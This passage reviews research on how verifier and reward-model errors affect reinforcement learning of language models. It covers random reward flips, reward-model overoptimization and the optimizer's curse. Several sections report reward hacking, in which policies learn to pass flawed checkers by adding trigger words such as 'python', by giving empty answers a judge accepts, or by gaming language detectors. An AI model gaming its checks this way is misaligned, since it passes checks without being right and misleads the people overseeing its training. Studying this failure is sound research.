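The experiment supports the rule about the sign of *J* better than the claim about fate, because the runs with positive *J* were still improving when they stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open where those runs would have ended.

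The two runs with *J* = 0.3 differ because σ differs. When only one answer in eight is right, rewards vary much less if the verifier passes few answers than if it passes most of them. So at the starting accuracy, the equation predicts that the run with false negatives learns about 2.3 times as fast as the run with false positives.

The collapse at *J* = −0.1 is more surprising, since a *J* this close to zero should have taken effect slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer answers. The training software cuts these off and gives them a reward of zero, which adds false negatives and lowers *J* further.

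### What normalization and a KL penalty add

*Noise-corrected GRPO* gives the exact factor by which random flips shrink the expected GRPO gradient for a prompt:

$$J \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of the true rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the observed rewards}}$$

At the 20% and 30% error rates, the factor is 0.50 when the policy solves a problem half the time, 0.31 when it solves it 90% of the time, and 0.11 at 99%. The factor is also low for very hard problems. Flips therefore shift weight towards moderately difficult problems, and the total gradient over all prompts may point in a slightly different direction from the clean one. With Dr.GRPO, which skips the division, the factor is *J*.

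The division also turns isolated verifier errors into large updates. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier gives them equal rewards and the policy learns nothing. With a 20% false positive rate, at least one of the eight passes in 83% of such groups. If exactly one passes, its advantage is 2.65, higher than the 1.73 that a right answer gets when two of eight are right. These updates average out over many groups, but each adds variance.

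With a KL penalty, reward errors change the final policy as well as the speed of learning, because the penalty's strength stays fixed while the reward signal shrinks. If the starting model is right 20% of the time and β = 0.2, the formula for the best policy without GRPO's division gives 97% right answers with a perfect verifier and 75% with *J* = 0.5. Rad and colleagues find a similar compromise between reward and penalty in their equation, where the final accuracy depends on *J*, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* proves that noise strictly lowers it. But the loss can be negligible. With β = 0.02, both verifiers lead to more than 99.9% right answers.

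### How much noise training tolerates in practice

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty and four answers per problem. They chose problems at random and inverted the rewards for all four answers to each. When they did this to 40% of the problems, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with clean rewards. When they did it to 50%, training collapsed.

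With 40% of rewards inverted, *J* is 0.2, so right answers still receive a higher average reward than wrong ones. The flips alone therefore don't require Lv and colleagues' explanation that wrong answers must still contain reasoning worth rewarding.

They inverted whole problems because they expected flips on individual answers to do little more than slow training. Under GRPO, however, Plesner and colleagues found flips on individual answers more harmful than flips on whole groups, as the previous section described. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, so with a flip rate *f* the expected advantages are 1 − 2*f* times the clean ones. Flips on individual answers change both the ranking within the group and the standard deviation of its rewards.

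In the same Python experiments, the loss grew from 0.5 percentage points with 15% of groups inverted to 8.4 points with 40%. These runs may overstate the tolerance for wrong verdicts, because Plesner and colleagues never flipped the 0.25 penalty for answers without a code block. Even with 50% inverted, where the test results carried no information on average, the score rose from 0.487 before training to a peak of 0.599, then fell to about 0.35.

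Other models' scores fell much more than expected from *J*. Lv and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B, which scored zero on MATH-500 when the rewards were inverted on 30% of problems, even though *J* was still 0.4. It had also done poorly with clean rewards. One possible reason is that a weak model often gets every answer to a problem wrong, which leaves no right answer to reinforce even when *J* is positive. Inverting the rewards on such a problem rewards all the wrong answers, and PPO does not subtract a group mean, which would cancel the shared error.

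*Noise-corrected GRPO* reports equally uneven results for Dr.GRPO with flips on individual answers. At the 20% and 30% error rates, accuracy on grade-school math fell from 74.3% to 65.9% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 65.7% to 53.0% for Llama-3.2-1B. On a harder benchmark with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives (*J* = 0.3), Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, attributes part of these losses to the training setup, which had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short run raised the noisy score by about 6 points. A positive *J* therefore guarantees that the expected update is in the right direction, but not that a particular run will end with a good model.

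### When random rewards raise scores

If rewards are completely random, *J* is zero and the expected REINFORCE gradient vanishes. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

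According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit leaves more room for increases in tokens that are already common, so training on balance strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, already tends to reason in the style of computer code, which often produces right answers. The improvement would then come from the algorithm and the model's earlier training, with no information from the reward.

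Others dispute this account. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the same study trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved performance steadily, random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse, which is the pattern *J* predicts.

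Whether random rewards help also depends on the training prompts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematical. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the model's score on MATH barely improved and its score on AMC, another math benchmark, fell.

These results weaken the evidence for noise tolerance, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B reached 70.2% on MATH-500 when they rewarded only stock phrases such as "we know that" and never checked the answer, though its accuracy later declined. Much of the rise from 5% to 72% may therefore have required little information about which answers were right. Random rewards were not enough, since the same model collapsed when they inverted the rewards for half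 the problems.

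## Systematic errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random flips occur at the same rate throughout training, whatever the policy writes, but the rate of a systematic error can rise because training shifts the policy towards answers that the verifier overrates. A verifier may err on 1% of the policy's answers before training and on most of the policy's answers afterwards.

### An error rate that moves with the policy

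Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and any answer containing a particular word. Before training, 20% of the policy's answers are right, and 1% are wrong but contain the word. The verifier therefore passes 1 in 80 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 1.25%, and *J* is 0.99. If the errors were random, they would hardly disturb learning.

Both kinds of accepted answer earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not determine how common each becomes. The baseline in *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) is the best policy under a KL penalty, which keeps the accepted answers in their starting proportions. With a very weak penalty, the policy in this example ends up right 95% of the time. If only 0.1% of its answers had been right at the start, the same flaw would leave it right 9% of the time. In both cases, nearly every remaining wrong answer contains the word, so the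 false-positive rate rises to almost 100% and *J* falls to almost zero.

Actual training can also change the proportions. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write *p* for the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, true accuracy is *p*(1 − *q*), and it changes at the rate

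$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[p(1-q)\big] = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The reward rises while accuracy falls whenever *p* is growing and the second term outweighs the first. For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, accuracy falls from 45% to 42%.

Moya and colleagues find two effects on *q*. The first always increases *q*, and does so more strongly when *q* is already large, because accepted errors supply a share *q* of the reward gradient. The second can increase or decrease *q*, depending on whether the updates that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. Their analysis uses exact gradients, so the growth of *q* does not come from sampling error, and a larger batch would not remove it.

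### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors on sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the true reward. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used 256 rollouts, four for each of 64 new problems.

The experiments started from an exact verifier and added one flaw at a time. Some versions flipped verdicts at random. Others rejected correct answers in a certain format or language, accepted answers that were close but wrong, or accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of 500 new problems that a model solves with a single sampled answer.

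| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Passes answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
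| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delayed run, the true reward lags behind that of the ideal run but ends near the same level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls below that level, and in a collapse, it eventually falls. The boundaries between these categories are loose. When the verifier rejected half of the right answers, OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points below its clean score, and Egashira and colleagues still count this as a delay.

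The plateaus occur because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, and these disappear once all four answers to a problem contain "Certainly". When the verifier passed near misses, its false-positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. The stalled models could still do the sums, though. The Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" flaw solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after clean training and 4.0% after training with the "python" flaw.

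The pattern held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model. Egashira and colleagues did not vary the number of rollouts, but the bias gradient does not depend on it. A larger batch does make a rare trigger more likely to appear. If one answer in 1,000 contains the trigger, a batch of 256 has a 23% chance of including at least one such answer, and a batch of 2,560 has a 92% chance.

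### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

Both models changed their answers beyond adding the rewarded word. The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. The model rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code that was never run, then made up an output. In one case it gave −33.0534 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern *t*. Let *S*<sub>*t*</sub> be the set of sampled answers that contain the pattern, and *A*\*(*y*) the advantage that an error-free verifier would give answer *y*. Then

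$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

If two of four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. A pattern that appears only in the two right answers has a conditional advantage of 1, and a pattern that appears in one right and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.

They then chose 51 three-token phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo3-7B's initial answers, and trained one model per phrase with a verifier that passed any answer containing it. Four of the runs show the main combinations:

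| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse. When the phrase was "reason step by", the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. A phrase with a positive conditional advantage usually leads to a plateau, even if it starts out rare, because training on correct answers makes it more common.

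A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear, even though every answer containing it earns the full reward. Right answers without the phrase are more common at the start, so they receive more of the reinforcement, and as their probability rises, everything else becomes less likely.

The two quantities sort the outcomes well, but the evidence comes from one model and one task, with a single run per phrase. A time limit stopped eighteen of the runs before they reached the planned 300 steps.

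The same verifier flaw can affect policies differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the flaw involving that word had no effect on it. However, when the verifier accepted near misses, it collapsed at most tolerances, while the two base models only stalled. Egashira and colleagues think this is because the instruct model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little signal for improvement.

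Whether a policy learns to exploit a flaw also depends on how reliably the verifier rewards it. When the verifier passed "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models no longer exploited the flaw. A "python" answer then earns 0.5 on average, less than an honest answer earns once the policy solves more than half of the problems.

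Length, the bias in the WebGPT example, was harder to exploit in this setting. When the verifier passed any answer whose length fell within a set interval, this only delayed most runs, and the false-positive rate stayed below 30%. Wider intervals did more harm, as did intervals near 300 tokens, roughly the length that answers reached in clean training. A rater who prefers longer answers may be easier to exploit, since the policy doesn't have to keep its answers within a narrow range of lengths.

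### Rejected right answers and one-sided tolerances

Systematic false negatives mostly slow learning, because they don't reward wrong answers. If a verifier rejects right answers in one format, the policy can still earn the full reward by giving right answers in another. A policy that earns the highest possible proxy reward is then always right.

Models could still learn even when the false-negative rate was close to 100%. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every answer that a language-detection program classified as English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo3-7B kept answering in English but inserted repetitive words that caused the program to misclassify its answers.

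However, the policy needs some way around the error. If the verifier rejects every answer to a class of problems, that class provides no training signal. Ordinary false negatives can also do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which correcting a rule-based mathematics checker's wrong rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

The near-miss experiment also shows that the initial error rate can be misleading. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted interval so that the verifier passed only answers on one side of the truth. This version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B.

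Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's guesses scatter evenly around the value it aims for. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 is the best strategy. If it accepts only 100 to 110, it rejects about half of the guesses aimed at 100, and aiming at 105 earns more reward. Training with the smaller interval therefore leads the policy to overshoot.

### Which flaw a policy finds

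Real verifiers have many flaws at once. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone bracket and the words "Thought process:".

A pattern's exposure is how often the policy produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. A pattern took over in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it had the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took over in only 6.

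A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from had a lower accuracy, 0.933, but policies exploited that model in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one.

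Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, an accepted empty answer is often one of the few rewarded answers in its group, and it receives about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on easy problems.

The original policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first added them to its training data. In the three runs without this step, no pattern became dominant within 300 updates. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which flaw comes first than about how often exploitation happens.

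Policies also tend to exploit a bias sooner when the feature it rewards accompanies good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a language-model judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The policy exploited six of eight such biases, starting between step 68 and step 478.

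The two latest cases involved self-praise, which was less common in good answers than in poor ones early in training. This matches the role of conditional advantage in the arithmetic experiments, though there were only six cases. On medical questions, training without the self-praise bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1.

### A leak that did little measurable harm

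Egashira and colleagues designed the flaws they studied, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied natural gaps in the tests for MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, so some wrong programs pass, and a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. A later extension, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per problem.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, rewarding one group of models with the original tests and the other with the extra tests. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Before the main runs, Zhang registered that the experiment would count as a success if the first group trailed the second by less than 1.5 percentage points on problems outside the training set, scored with the extra tests.

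The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the gap on new problems was 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75. False positives did not clearly become more common during training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded answers in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last.

By Zhang's audit, about 48% of those false positives contained real mistakes, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The others included correct programs that failed because of faults in the extra tests.

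In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to incorrect programs and pushed the policy the wrong way. But the policy had no obvious common trick to learn. In the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs with verified mistakes were different. The untrained models also already produced the characteristic wrong outputs, so Zhang concluded that the tests were selecting existing mistakes and the policy wasn't learning new ones from them.

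The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short problems and 400 steps. Runs of 800 steps with two other model families also showed no growth in exploitation, but the test on one family would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

Training also improved both groups only slightly, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain, so the result rules out a large absolute loss but not the loss of a meaningful share of the gain.

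### Errors that many prompts share

Li, Pandey and Chen suggest why Zhang's leak had so little effect while a single word ruined Egashira and colleagues' models. The same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, so training on a prompt where a wrong answer passes makes that answer more likely on other prompts, and training on one where it fails makes it less likely. An answer containing "python" passes on every problem, while a wrong program usually passes on only one and fails on the rest.

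In one experiment, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters was trained on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem, and the number of problems with the same error varied. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, when each problem had its own error, 2.5% of accepted answers were wrong and accuracy was 97%. When all the problems had the same error, 16% were wrong and accuracy was 84%. When each problem had a separate copy of the model, so that no parameters were shared, the number of problems with the same error no longer affected the results.

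The direction was clearer in some setups than in others. The rise from 13% to 16% was within the margin of error at the learning rate used for this comparison, but with sampled GRPO the shared error clearly came to dominate. At higher learning rates, even errors specific to one problem could grow.

In another test, Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs to a verifier, each of which removed the same number of errors. Removing the error shared by all problems left accuracy 8 points higher than removing scattered errors, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, because they have not tested it on a real language model. It also does not fit Zhang's results perfectly. It predicts that errors specific to one problem should become rarer, but Zhang found that they stayed roughly steady.

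### How a taste for goblins spread

A commercial model showed the same kind of spread. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

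The reward meant to encourage a playful style also favoured metaphors with creatures. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it examined. OpenAI does not report how much higher. A single mention did no harm, and the habit did not show up as a sudden drop in any test score.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as training data, which carries habits from one stage of training to the next. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

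OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than its predecessor even though it never had that personality. OpenAI gave the model in its coding tool, Codex, an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

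This investigation was done after the fact and had no comparison run without the reward, so it can't show how much each step contributed. But the parallel increase with and without the Nerdy prompt is still good evidence that a reward bias can affect answers the biased reward never scored.

### How much the error rate still matters

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. Exploitable errors lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. In one study of such errors, replacing 10% of the reference answers with a model's own wrong answers lowered average accuracy by 1.5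 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8 points.

Natural flaws can be as damaging as artificial ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the judge was susceptible to stock openings, and 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Researchers often can't tell whether an error is exploitable until they train a policy on it, which weakens this classification. If they call an error exploitable because a policy exploited it, the finding that exploitable errors do more harm is partly true by definition. Conditional advantage and exposure avoid this problem because researchers can measure them before training, but so far the evidence for them comes from small models and mostly from flaws or habits that researchers introduced.

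The rate of a specific error is also still informative. Lyu and colleagues could use the judge's false-positive rate for each pattern to distinguish exploited from unexploited patterns fairly well, though exposure did better. However, the average error rate over all the answers that a policy gives before training is misleading.

It is also unclear how quickly ordinary verifiers get worse as a policy improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. That verifier had no reference answers, and the study involved no reinforcement learning. For verifiers with reference answers, Gupta and Joshi treat a similar decline as a hypothesis.

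Researchers also disagree about what to look for in a verifier. Plesner and colleagues recommend high precision, meaning that most accepted answers are right, while Rad and colleagues recommend the highest *J*. The arithmetic experiments favour precision, since rejecting right answers did much less harm than accepting wrong ones that the policy could learn to produce. However, a verifier that is too strict may give no reward on the hardest problems.

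## How random labelling errors become fixed errors in the reward model

A random labelling error can become a systematic error in the reward model. Suppose a rater comparing two answers clicks the wrong button by accident. A reward model trained on that label may score answers like the one wrongly preferred too high. Every rollout of that kind then gets the same undeserved reward, as it would if the raters were biased.

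### What a new sample redraws

In the two-answer example, the true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. Unbiased raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula prefer the better answer about 55% of the time. If a developer trains a reward model on 100 comparisons of these two answers, the worse answer has about a 13.5% chance of winning more often and getting the higher score. With 1,000 comparisons, the chance is below 0.1%.

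If the reward model does learn the wrong order, more labels would probably correct it, but more rollouts only make the wrong step more certain. Whether an error is random therefore depends on what the developer redraws, since a labelling slip is random across labels but stays fixed across rollouts.

Training also adds random errors. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings. The models' scores for the same answer to a question about who created Superman varied widely.

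### Rollout noise, estimation error and rater bias

Let *g*<sub>*M*</sub> be the exact policy gradient under a reward model trained on *M* comparisons, and *g*<sub>∞</sub> the exact gradient under the reward model that unlimited comparisons from the same raters would produce. The error in the estimated gradient then has three parts:

$$\hat g - g = \underbrace{(\hat g - g_M)}_{\text{rollout noise}} + \underbrace{(g_M - g_\infty)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(g_\infty - g)}_{\text{rater bias}}$$

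| Part of the error | What redraws it | More rollouts | More comparisons from the same raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout noise | Sampling new answers | Shrink it | No effect |
| Estimation error | Collecting new labels and retraining | No effect | Shrink it |
| Rater bias | Changing how the raters judge | No effect | No effect |

The split assumes that the reward model is large enough to represent the raters' preferences. A model that is too small keeps some error no matter how many labels it trains on.

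If the estimation error averages zero over possible datasets, the mean squared error is the sum of the three parts' mean squares. Suppose the raters in the two-answer example like length and overrate the worse answer by 0.3. With *K* rollouts and *M* comparisons of the two answers, the mean squared error at θ = 0 is about

$$\frac{0.28}{K} + \frac{0.25}{M} + 0.0056$$

With 100 rollouts and 100 comparisons, this comes to 0.0109. Increasing the rollouts to 1,000 lowers it to 0.0084, and increasing the comparisons to 1,000 as well lowers it to 0.0062, nearly all of which is rater bias.

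### Why the highest score is usually too high

Estimation error does more harm than its average size suggests, because training favours the answers with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high only by mistake. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis and showed that even when every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than its estimate.

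If the scores of three equally good answers have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each error averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 10 answers, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, and with 100 answers, 2.51. For very large *N*, the overestimate approaches √(2 ln *N*), but this formula is far off for small *N*. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that for four options it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03.

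If a developer averages *N* independent scores of a single answer, the error shrinks like 1/√*N*, but if the developer scores *N* answers once each and picks the best, the error in the winning score grows with *N*.

| *N* | Typical error after averaging *N* scores of one answer | Average overestimate of the best of *N* equally good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.51 |
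| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3.24 |

Averaging 100 scores for each of 100 answers cuts the overestimate from 2.51 to 0.25, but only if the errors in those scores are independent. The scores therefore can't all come from the same reward model.

When the answers are equally good, the overestimate leads to disappointment but not to a worse choice. When they differ in quality, the overestimate is smaller, because the best answer is more likely to get the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) gives figures for three options. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is 0.54 too high and the best option wins 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave overestimates of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in its simulation.

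Hu and Tang measured the same effect in loops where a language model proposes four rewrites of its own instructions each round and keeps one that scores better on a small test set. When the loop reused the same 16 test questions throughout, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Extra questions have the same role as extra labels in RLHF because they average out the error in each score before selection.

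### When choosing the top score still helps

Picking a high score can still be a good idea. Suppose both the true rewards and the errors are normally distributed and independent of each other. An answer whose score is *u* above average then has an expected true reward above average by

$$u \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

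If the two variances are both 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers scores 3.55 above average and its true reward is 1.77 above average, so half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, expected true reward always rises with the score, so selecting from more answers never lowers the expected true reward.

This changes when some scores are much less certain than others. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three answers, where the worst answer had the least reliable score. They drew the scores 1,000 times with unbiased errors, and each time shifted the policy towards the answers that scored well. In 39% of cases, the policy ended up worse than choosing uniformly at random. When they gave less weight to uncertain scores, this happened in 0.15% of cases.

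Smith and Winkler recommend a similar adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If all the scores are equally noisy and that expected value is the same for every answer, the adjustment corrects the forecast without changing which answer scores highest. It can change the choice when some answers' scores are noisier than others, as happens when a reward model is trained on many answers of one kind and few of another.

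### Overoptimization with a simulated true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and defined its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher true reward as better. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized policies against these proxies.

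They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other method was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting policy's average true reward is zero, these formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

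Each method has its own α, which describes the gain from optimization, and β, which describes how quickly that gain fades. With best-of-*n*, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and confirmed it up to *n* = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

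Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also raised the true reward and narrowed its gap to the proxy reward, although α and β varied less regularly with the number of comparisons than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

Adding new comparisons lowered the reward model's loss far more than repeating old ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and going over the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

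The optimizer's curse explains part of the gap between proxy and true reward, but it can't make the true reward fall with the normal errors described above. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the dataset, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that good average accuracy doesn't prevent this. It constructs a model that predicts outcomes accurately across randomly chosen treatments, but the treatment it ranks highest achieves nothing.

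All these curves measure estimation error and the limits of small reward models, but not rater bias, because the simulated labels came from the true reward. With human labels, a reward model could match its raters perfectly, show no overoptimization by this measure and still train the policy to please biased raters. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention labellers who choose answers that only appear to do what the labellers want.

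In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) flipped 25% of the labels at random to make them more realistic. This increases the estimation error, but the better answer still has a 75% chance of winning each comparison, so the simulated raters remain unbiased.

### How much more comparisons help

The gains from extra comparisons shrink quickly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels rose by about 0.015 times the logarithm of the dataset size. If that is the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds about 1 percentage point. Accuracy here means agreement with the raters, so a reward model that copies their biases scores well.

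Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what *M* comparisons can achieve. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the labels carry no information about any others. Even a policy that knew the best of those answers could gain only the expected maximum of 2*M* draws, which is the quantity behind the optimizer's curse. Moving a limited distance from the starting policy imposes a second limit, and together they give

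$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less wastes information in the labels, and allowing more risks overoptimization.

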